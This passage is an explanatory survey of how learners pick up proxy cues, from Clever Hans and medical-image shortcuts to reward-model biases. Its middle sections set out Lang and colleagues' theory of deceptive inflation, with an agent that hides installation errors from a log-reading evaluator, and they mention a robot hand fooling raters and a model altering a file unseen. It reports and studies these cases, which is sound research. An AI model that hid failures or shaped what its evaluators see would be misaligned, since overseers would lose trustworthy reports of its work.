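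Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, changed the scene in the opposite way. Their simulated robot learned to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. When the researchers removed those six, success fell from 89% to 23%. They attribute this to false correlations, but the six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, so they could not have been correlated with the teacher's choice of action. The robot may have used them as landmarks to locate the red cube, or the emptier table may have looked unfamiliar. A version of de Haan and colleagues' method raised success without the six cubes to 82%, which is compatible with either explanation.

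### The horse that watched its questioners

A teacher can supply a proxy cue without knowing it. In 1904, a horse called Hans seemed to read, do sums and name the days of the week, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had spent years teaching him. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explains how he found out what the horse was responding to.

Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present knew it. In the addition tests, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so only the horse could know both.

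| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that the horse's fatigue or mood couldn't explain the failures. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner, but in only two of 35 when he couldn't. Hans tried hard to see the questioner and, as far as Pfungst could tell, never looked at the objects he was supposed to count.

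After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they relaxed, and their heads jerked slightly upwards. Hans stopped about 0.3 seconds later. When Pfungst asked for 13 but deliberately stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. The farther Pfungst leaned, the faster Hans tapped. Von Osten leaned farther when he expected a large number, so Hans tapped faster, which people had taken as a sign of intelligence.

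Hans received bread, carrots or sugar for right answers. He could earn them by watching for the jerk of the questioner's head instead of adding, as long as the questioner knew the answer. When a teacher knows every answer, the lessons never include a case where these two methods give different results. Responding to the head movement was also much easier to learn than arithmetic.

The questioners did not know they were giving a signal, and Pfungst gave it himself before he discovered it. In the laboratory, he took the horse's place and tapped with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two made the telltale jerk, which was seldom as large as a millimetre. In another series, he guessed which of several words, such as "up" or "left", people had in mind, and was right 73% of the time. Some of these people learned from him that small movements of their heads and eyes gave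 them away, but still found the movements very difficult, or even almost impossible, to suppress. Hans failed when the movements were deliberately suppressed. Pfungst could also make the jerk deliberately, but couldn't keep it as consistently small as when it was involuntary.

The signals also adapted to the learner. People thinking of "left" normally moved their eyes left. When Pfungst responded to that thought by raising his arm, one person was regularly looking up after about seven tests, without noticing it. A teacher who works with a learner for years may therefore develop signals that suit that learner.

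Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. He set up 20 tests in which the sound supposedly couldn't reach the horse, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 tests in which it supposedly could, every answer was right. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly even when the sound was supposedly blocked. Von Osten's expectations had evidently affected his own movements, and through them the horse's answers, so his tests seemed to confirm his theory. Like the people who explained how they catch a ball, he was confident in a theory that didn't describe what he was actually doing.

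### Marks that doctors leave in the picture

The ruler beside a mole is a signal of the same kind, because it reflects the dermatologist's worry about the mole. Surgeons also draw on the skin around moles that concern them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition*, tested a commercial classifier on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink beside them. The ink raised the number of harmless moles classified as melanoma from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the number fell to three.

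Chest drains resemble the brake light more closely, because they result from the diagnosis. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient who is already being treated. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured a classifier's area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The area was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients without one, who most need a correct diagnosis.

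A proxy cue can also come from the hospital, with no doctor's judgement involved. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every X-ray from the first system above every X-ray from the second, without looking at the lungs, gave an area under the curve of 0.86. A pneumonia classifier trained on the pooled X-rays had an area under the curve of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

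These networks are older, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current medical models. But training still rewards the use of cues the teacher did not intend, even with larger models and more data. The robot models of 2026 are far larger than these classifiers, and they rely on viewpoints and familiar places for the same reason.

### What raters reward without meaning to

Choices between options can also mislead a learner about what the teacher wants. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues on learning a reward from people's choices between pairs of robot movements. In three tasks, the learned reward depended on the wrong cues even after many comparisons. Demonstrations designed to teach made learning more efficient, but all the methods the researchers tried for collecting preferences were prone to this problem.

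In language models, the best-known proxy cue is length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of answers in which one version had more of a given feature, and found that reward models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. These features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a positive correlation with the scores of a strong reward model (0.36).

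A confident tone has a similar effect. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached statements of high or low confidence to answers and found that reward models tended to score the high-confidence versions higher, whether or not the answer was good. A language model trained with such a reward can score better by sounding more confident, even if its answers are no more accurate.

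A reward model can come to prefer a confident tone for two reasons. Raters may be swayed by the tone, in which case the model has correctly learned a cue that they use but would probably reject if asked about it. Or raters may judge only the content, and a confident tone happens to accompany good content in the pairs they see. Adding pairs in which tone and content conflict would help in the second case, but in the first it would only confirm the preference, because the raters' choices would follow the tone.

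### Different cues that are not wrong

A model that uses a cue its teachers don't use may also have found something they missed. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. The network could tell men from women with an area under the curve of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs reveal a person's sex.

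Unlike the ruler, this cue does not seem to come from how the photographs were taken. The people who took them had no obvious reason to treat men's and women's eyes differently, and a similar network kept much of its accuracy on images from elsewhere. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on images from the UK Biobank, a large research collection. It correctly predicted sex for 86.5% of new Biobank images and 78.6% of 252 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy on the Moorfields images was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This suggests that part of the cue lies in the anatomy of that region, and that disease can hide it.

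People can sometimes learn such a cue from the machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without a human teacher, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were uncommon in human games and that helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves. Then they gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than before. The study had only four players and no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it shows that a cue can be useful and teachable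 even if no human expert had been using it.

What separates these cues from the ruler is whether they keep predicting the truth when circumstances change. If $y$ is the truth, $c$ the cue and $e$ the setting, such as a clinic, a valid cue satisfies

$$P_e(y \mid c)=P(y \mid c)\quad\text{for every setting } e \text{ in which people will use the model}$$

In the original clinic, 98% of the moles photographed with a ruler are suspicious. Suppose another clinic puts a ruler in every photograph and 10% of its moles are suspicious. A mole photographed with a ruler there has a 10% chance of being suspicious, so the ruler tells the doctor nothing new. The formula doesn't include whether the dermatologist uses the cue, so a model can use different cues from its teacher and still be right about cancer.

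Few cues meet the condition perfectly. The retinal cue predicts sex less well in diseased eyes, and even an irregular border means something different in a clinic whose patients a specialist has already screened. Chess is an unusually easy case because its rules are the same everywhere and a player can test a concept by playing on from the position. If a model bases its answer on tissue far from a tumour, the condition suggests testing it on images from another hospital's scanner. The model should still predict cancer there if it uses a texture like the one radiologists seem to sense in half a second, but not if it relies on the imprint of the first hospital's scanner.

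## When the teacher judges results it sees only in part

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to try to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt in each. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video.

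The two-armed robot that copied its operator failed because the operator could see a block that the robot's camera couldn't. With the grasping hand, the people judging the video lacked information, because a video from one angle shows little depth. They wanted the hand to hold the object and wrongly believed that it did, rather than being swayed by an irrelevant property, as raters may be by length or a confident tone. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

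### Why training rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this situation mathematically. Let $s$ be the full sequence of states that the world passes through while the agent works, and let $G(s)$ be its *return*, the total reward that the evaluator would give it if they knew everything. The evaluator receives only an observation, $O(s)$, such as a video or a log file. From this they form a belief, $B(s' \mid O(s))$, about how likely each possible sequence $s'$ is. They then judge the work by its expected return under that belief:

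$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

This is the work's apparent return. In the model, the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with apparent return as the score, so the evaluator usually prefers the option that looks better but sometimes picks the one that looks worse.

Standard reward modeling uses the same formula but assumes the evaluator saw everything. In the formula, each difference in score gives a different probability of preferring A to B. With enough comparisons, the reward model can therefore recover the difference in score from how often people prefer A. These scores are the apparent returns, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

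The next stage of training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score. If $P^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the policy produces sequence $s$, that average is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\sum_s P^\pi(s)\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\Big[\sum_s P^\pi(s)\,B(s'\mid O(s))\Big]G(s')$$

The bracketed term is the average probability the evaluator gives to $s'$ having happened. The true average return, $J(\pi)$, uses the actual probability $P^\pi(s')$ instead. An agent can therefore raise its score by making good outcomes happen or by making the evaluator believe they did.

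### Two ways to look better

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the reverse:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)) \qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$, and the difference between them is the gap between appearance and reality:

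$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training selects with the policy that is truly best. The selected policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it more than the best policy. It shows *overjustification* if it is worse than the best policy and the evaluator underestimates it less than the best policy. An agent that overjustifies spends effort proving that it did well. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

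Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It states that if the selected policy, which looks best, is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the selected policy must show at least one of these faults. Moving from the truly best policy to the selected one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ increases. Since this difference equals $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$, either $\bar E^+$ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ has fallen, which is overjustification, or both.

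Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The theorem also concerns fully optimised policies, and it does not show how large the errors will be.

### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. Installing the drivers for a graphics card earns the agent 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses 6.

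If the log shows the drivers and then nothing, the agent may have stopped, for 1 point in total, or hidden a failure, for −5. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. They then value the silent log at −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. The table shows average returns for this evaluator when CUDA installs successfully half the time, and for a more suspicious evaluator when it succeeds only one time in ten.

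| After installing the drivers, the agent... | True return (50% success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but training teaches it to hide them. This happens with any evaluator who gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/6, so even someone who is 80% sure that a log without errors means a hidden failure would reward the agent for hiding them.

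Greater suspicion stops the hiding but causes a different problem. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, since CUDA will probably fail. But the evaluator now judges a silent log so harshly that the agent attempts the installation anyway, and the evaluator sees it fail nine times out of ten. This is overjustification, and it makes the agent do worse even though it had nothing to hide.

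The example shows an incentive but is not evidence that coding agents behave this way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment that comes closer to such evidence. Denison and colleagues observed a language model altering a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist.

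Some evidence also comes from human evaluators. Lang's blog post about the 2024 paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, applies the theorem to answers that are either right or wrong. If training doesn't change how often a model is right, evaluators should accept more of its wrong answers, reject fewer of its right ones, or both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that people accepted more wrong answers after such training, but did not find that they rejected fewer right ones. Lang expects a larger study would also find fewer right answers rejected. The evaluators in Wen's study were short of time or expertise, which the theory covers only by analogy.

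### What the feedback can still reveal

If the evaluator's belief causes the problem, developers who knew that belief might be able to correct for it. A second installation example shows how. The agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which succeeds half the time. The total becomes 6 if this works and 0 if it fails. The log normally reports only errors, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can choose a longer log that confirms success, but this lowers the total by 1 point because the evaluator dislikes reading it.

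The best policy is to try NumPy with the normal log, which earns 3 points on average. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success. They then value a silent log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5 points, so standard training produces an agent that stops after Python and lets them assume it succeeded. If they are only 10% confident, they value a silent log at 1.5 points, and the agent chooses the long log.

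Now suppose the developers know that the evaluator is 90% confident of a silent success. Because the return is the sum of the rewards for each step, the developers can work out from the evaluator's ratings of unambiguous logs that stopping after Python is worth 1. If a silent success is worth $x$, then $0.1\times1+0.9x=5.5$, so $x=6$, and the learner can find the best policy even though the evaluator is never certain of seeing a silent success.

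In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the learner can infer from the ratings only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, adding 100 points to a success with errors hidden and subtracting 100 from a success with errors logged changes none of the evaluator's choices. A learner that settled on these altered values would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's belief.

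Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\ \text{ for every observation } o$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $G'$ must be a sum of rewards for separate states. They call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. In the NumPy example it contains only zero, so the feedback determines everything that matters. When it contains anything else, further comparisons of the same kind can't reduce it, and the loss from choosing the wrong $\tilde G$ can be arbitrarily large in some environments. In one of their examples, a learner that models the belief correctly can end up with a worse policy than standard training would produce.

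They tested both methods on the two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator, in four settings. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's belief found it in three settings, but in the fourth, the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, the agent still hid errors. One of the three successes was luck, because according to the theory, the feedback in that setting also fits worse policies. In further runs with different penalties and beliefs, the agent's behaviour under standard training changed where the formulas predicted, except in four runs of the NumPy task. The simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions exactly, so these results confirm the calculations but don't show how well the method would work with people.

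### Getting the missing facts from the model

Another approach is to give the evaluator the information they lack, which the agent may already have. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this idea. In the problem it describes, developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions that lead to footage they like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. In a standard example, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model may need to represent the theft internally, although nobody watching the screen can see it.

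*Eliciting latent knowledge* means training the model to report such facts honestly. If that worked, the evaluator could ask before giving a rating whether the diamond was still there, or whether the installation had failed.

Developers can ask the model questions and reward correct answers, but only where they know what is correct. In those cases, a model that reports what is true gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. Human belief is a proxy for the truth, and the two differ when the footage misleads people, which is also when people label answers wrongly. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described this problem as unsolved.

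The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers can sometimes find out what an AI system has done by checking its actions and written reasoning, but that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

### Modelling belief with features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré replace those probabilities with a list of features that the evaluator believes are present, each with a strength. The evaluator's rating is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature. This model also covers an evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands some of it.

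For example, a code reviewer might care about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. Suppose they rate four pieces of code and don't notice that one contains a vulnerability. Their ratings then contain no information about how they value vulnerabilities, so a learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are good.

Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices can fix this. In Lang and Forré's example, the reviewer believes that this piece differs from the one they misjudged only in having a vulnerability, so the difference between the two ratings shows how much they dislike vulnerabilities. This works even if the reviewer keeps misjudging the earlier piece, provided the developers know that they do.

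Developers won't know an evaluator's exact list of features. Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a different list if fixed weighted sums of its features reproduce both the evaluator's real features and the evaluator's beliefs about those features, and if no ambiguity remains. They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large pretrained model, which may already represent most of the concepts people use, but they haven't tested this. A longer list is more likely to include what the evaluator cares about, but it can also leave more ambiguity.

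Prior knowledge can reduce that ambiguity, as Lang and Forré show with a small version of the grasping problem. A hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below, so they can't always tell whether the hand is level with the button. The learner starts with the information that only pressing can earn a reward. Ambiguity remains if the learner allows every arrangement of hand and button to have its own value, because some mirror images look identical from below, but it disappears if the learner assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change its value.

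### When the evaluator can't explain the belief

Both versions of the theory need someone to supply the evaluator's belief. Fitting a model to the evaluator's choices, much as researchers fit a lens-model equation to a judge's answers, would not be enough to estimate that belief, because the choices depend on both beliefs and values. For example, an evaluator could rate the silent NumPy log 5.5 because they are 90% confident of a success worth 6 points or 50% confident of a success worth 10.

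To separate the two, developers have to ask the evaluator what they think happened. An evaluator who relies on a tacit cue can't say what in the log made them suspicious, but they may be able to say how suspicious they are. The radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could rate how likely they were to recall the patient without being able to point to anything. Developers can therefore collect beliefs case by case. But training leads the agent to produce logs unlike those the evaluator has already judged, and nobody can confidently predict the evaluator's beliefs about such logs without knowing which cue the evaluator uses.

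Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief leads to only a small error in the inferred return. How small it must be depends on the task. The NumPy evaluator, for example, is 10% confident that silence means success and values a silent log at 1.5 points. If the developers assume 20%, they will infer that a silent success is worth 3.5 points instead of 6, and the agent will go back to writing long logs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly concludes that when a system must estimate a user's hidden goals and beliefs, the benefit of using those estimates depends on how accurate they are.

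The assumption that evaluators choose almost rationally is also doubtful, because the method would treat any consistent bias, such as a preference for a confident tone, as something evaluators value. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

The model may be too pessimistic in one respect, though, because it keeps the evaluator's belief fixed while the agent learns. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge every policy at its true average return, so the agent would have no incentive to mislead. Real evaluators can get closer to this by investigating a sample of silent logs. If they found that most of these logs concealed failures, their suspicion would rise above 5/6 and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors.

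Such checks can also reduce the ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on partial information. In the CUDA example, the evaluator would need to see the complete records of only two runs in which errors were hidden, one that succeeded and one that failed. If the developers also knew the evaluator's belief about the other logs, comparisons that included these two runs would remove the ambiguity entirely.

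## When demonstrations pin down the intended concept

In the software example, complete records of just two runs could be enough to show what the evaluator wanted. Demonstrations can also be enough to teach a model which moles the dermatologist considers suspicious, but only under three conditions. The model must be able to represent the intended cue. The demonstrations must include conflict cases, such as an irregular mole without a ruler. The model must not be biased so strongly toward the proxy cue that it treats those cases as exceptions.

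### What the learner can represent

A model that sees only single close-ups can't learn a concept that depends on a mole's growth. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, offer a way to measure how much such a gap matters. They describe each situation $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$, and assume that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of those features:

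$$R(s)=\mathbf w^{*}\cdot\phi(s)$$

They scale the weights so that $\mathbf w^{*}$ has length 1. The learner observes $A\phi(s)$ instead of $\phi(s)$, where $A$ is a matrix they call the learner's *worldview*. $A$ may drop some features or blend several into one. Two situations look identical to the learner if their features differ only along a direction $v$ that $A$ erases ($Av=0$).

The *teaching risk* is the length of the part of $\mathbf w^{*}$ that lies in the erased directions:

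$$\rho(A;\mathbf w^{*})=\max_{Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1}\ \mathbf w^{*}\cdot v$$

Suppose a dermatologist gives the border a weight of 0.8 and growth a weight of 0.6. The teaching risk is 0.6 for a learner that sees only the border and 1, the maximum, for a learner that sees neither.

The risk limits how much worse than the teacher the learner can do. Add up each feature over time, counting later steps for less, and call the average totals for a policy its feature totals. If the learner's feature totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's, as seen through the learner's worldview, then

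$$|R(\pi_T)-R(\pi_L)|<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;\mathbf w^{*})\,D$$

Here $R(\pi_T)$ and $R(\pi_L)$ are the total rewards of the teacher's and learner's policies, and $D$ is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. $\sigma(A)$ measures how much the worldview shrinks the differences it doesn't erase. Better copying reduces the first term on the right but not the second.

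Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. An agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and the rewards for the cells, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The squares of these numbers add up to 2.5. The teaching risk is the square root of the fraction of this total that comes from cells the learner can't see.

| Cells the learner can see | Rewards it can't see | Teaching risk |
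|---|---|---|
| Middle | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 |
| Middle and rightmost | −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Middle, rightmost and leftmost | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 |

Seeing the middle cell doesn't lower the risk at all, because that cell has no reward. The end cells lower it most.

In larger grid worlds, Haug and colleagues gave learners random worldviews and had them copy an optimal teacher. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even at fairly high risk, so the bound is often too pessimistic.

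The teacher has to know the weights $\mathbf w^{*}$ to calculate the risk, but a teacher who relies on a tacit cue doesn't know them. A lens-model equation fitted to the teacher's judgements could estimate the weights, but only for measured cues.

### Why the best performance can be a poor lesson

An optimal teacher in the five-cell world goes to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run (before scaling the weights). Suppose the learner sees only the middle cell and tries to visit it as often as the teacher does. Copying the teacher would achieve this, but so would going left and alternating between the first two cells, which earns −0.75 per step.

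Now suppose the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between that cell and the one to its right. This earns less, only 0.25 per step, but it is safer to learn from. The learner can still mistake it for its mirror image, which loses only 0.25 per step.

The lesson is safer only in the worst case, which is all that Haug and colleagues claim. A learner that is equally likely to go either way averages zero with both teachers. The teacher also has to know what the learner can see to choose the safer lesson.

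### How many conflict cases to expect

A learner with no teaching risk can still learn the wrong cue. The bound applies only in the environment where the teacher gave the demonstrations, and in the original clinic, a model that uses the ruler loses just two points of accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by where the shape appeared. The training pictures included no conflict cases, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was what mattered. When the researchers removed the link between shape and location, the network did no better than guessing.

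In the mole example, 2% of photographs are conflict cases. If a developer collects $n$ photographs independently, the probability that none of them is a conflict case is

$$0.98^{\,n}$$

The probability is 36% for 50 photographs, 13% for 100 and 5% for 150. If only one photograph in 500 were a conflict case, it would take about 1,500 photographs to reduce it to 5%.

These figures cover only one proxy cue, but a photograph may contain many, such as ink, dark corners or the colour of the lighting. Suppose there are 20 proxies, and each conflicts with the border in 2% of photographs, independently of the others. With 150 photographs, there is a 63% chance that at least one proxy never conflicts with the border. With 300 photographs, the chance falls to about 5%. Real proxies may be harder to rule out, because some never conflict with the border in the clinic where the developer collects the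 data.

### When conflict cases look like exceptions

A few conflict cases may not be enough to overcome a learner's initial preference. If the dermatologist gives the better label 95% of the time, the two conflict cases in the original 100 photographs favour the border by 361 to 1, but a learner that starts out favouring the ruler by 1,000 to 1 will still favour the ruler. A third case would make it favour the border. Since conflict cases make up 2% of photographs, the learner will need 150 photographs, on average, to see three. If the dermatologist gives the better label only 75% of the time, the learner will need seven conflict cases, or about 350 photographs.

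Neural networks have biases rather than explicit starting odds like these. One is a bias toward cues that are easy to extract, which the theoretical analysis in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) suggests is inevitable in nonlinear networks.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observed such a preference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, although training had provided no reason to favour colour over shape.

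Training can also stop too early for conflict cases to matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this for agents that learn from a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training situations are conflict cases, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in each conflict case, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can therefore stop at an agent that ignores the intended goal. Likewise, training could stop at the mole model that uses only the ruler if its developers are satisfied with 98%. The theorem proves that this can happen, but not how often it will.

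Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many conflict cases are enough in practice by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was a proxy for "go to the cheese". The mouse learned to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough. A third task, collecting keys to open chests, also needed about 10% conflict cases. In earlier work, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was normally at the right-hand end of a video-game level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

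The mole example's 2% would therefore have been enough in two of these four tasks. A plausible reason for the difference between corner and dish is that an agent can head for a fixed corner without recognising any object, whereas it has to recognise the dish as well as the cheese. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around one corner, and found that the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

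A developer can raise the share of conflict cases without knowing in advance which cases they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour mazes with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method picks more of those mazes. In the corner task, it was enough for 1% of mazes to be conflict cases. The strongest version worked in every task, even when only one maze in 100,000 was a conflict case, but it calculated the best possible reward for each maze exactly. A version that had to estimate that reward from the agent's own attempts did worse than ordinary training in the key-and-chest task. All of these methods need a correct reward in the rare cases, which for moles would mean a correct label from the dermatologist.

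### When teacher and learner find different things similar

A learner that has seen one labelled example must decide which other cases the label covers. It will probably extend the label to cases it finds similar, so a correct example can mislead it if it judges similarity differently from the teacher.

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested this with a task called GRADE. A teacher and a student each see the same items on a grid, but the researchers swap some items on one grid, so items that are neighbours for the teacher may be far apart for the student. The teacher reveals the label of one item from each category, and the student labels the rest. The researchers could vary how closely the two grids matched and how often the teacher's labels were wrong.

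In experiments with 480 people as students and computer programs as teachers, students generally did better when the grids were more alike. They did about as well with an error-free teacher at an alignment of 0.3 as with one that got 40% of labels wrong at an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid. Many people didn't seem to expect columns, and several labelled the items in a tiled pattern instead of following the nearest example. This is a small case of a built-in preference overriding a teacher's examples.

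The researchers varied the teachers' error rates after collecting the students' answers. Each student had only one lesson and no sign of how reliable the teacher was. The trade-off between 40% errors and better alignment may therefore not hold in a real course, where students can ask questions and notice mistakes.

In simulations, a teacher who adapted the examples to the students did very well with one student. The advantage shrank quickly as the class grew, because the teacher had to choose one set of examples for students who saw the items differently. A developer who publishes one set of demonstrations for many different models faces a similar problem.

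Another approach is to change how the learner judges similarity before teaching it anything. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this for image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Lampinen and Greff give an example in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Google DeepMind's November 2025 announcement of the work's publication in *Nature*. When asked to pick the odd one out from pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most image models choose the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

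The researchers had millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on so few images would overfit to them and lose skills it had already learned. So they trained a small add-on to an existing model until the model's choices resembled people's, then used it to generate choices for about a million other images. They called this dataset AligNet and trained other image models on it.

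They then compared the models with 473 people on new odd-one-out questions. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After the training, agreement rose to 66% to 69%. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The models could exceed that figure because they had learned something close to the average human answer. The models had also become less certain about the questions that people took longer to answer.

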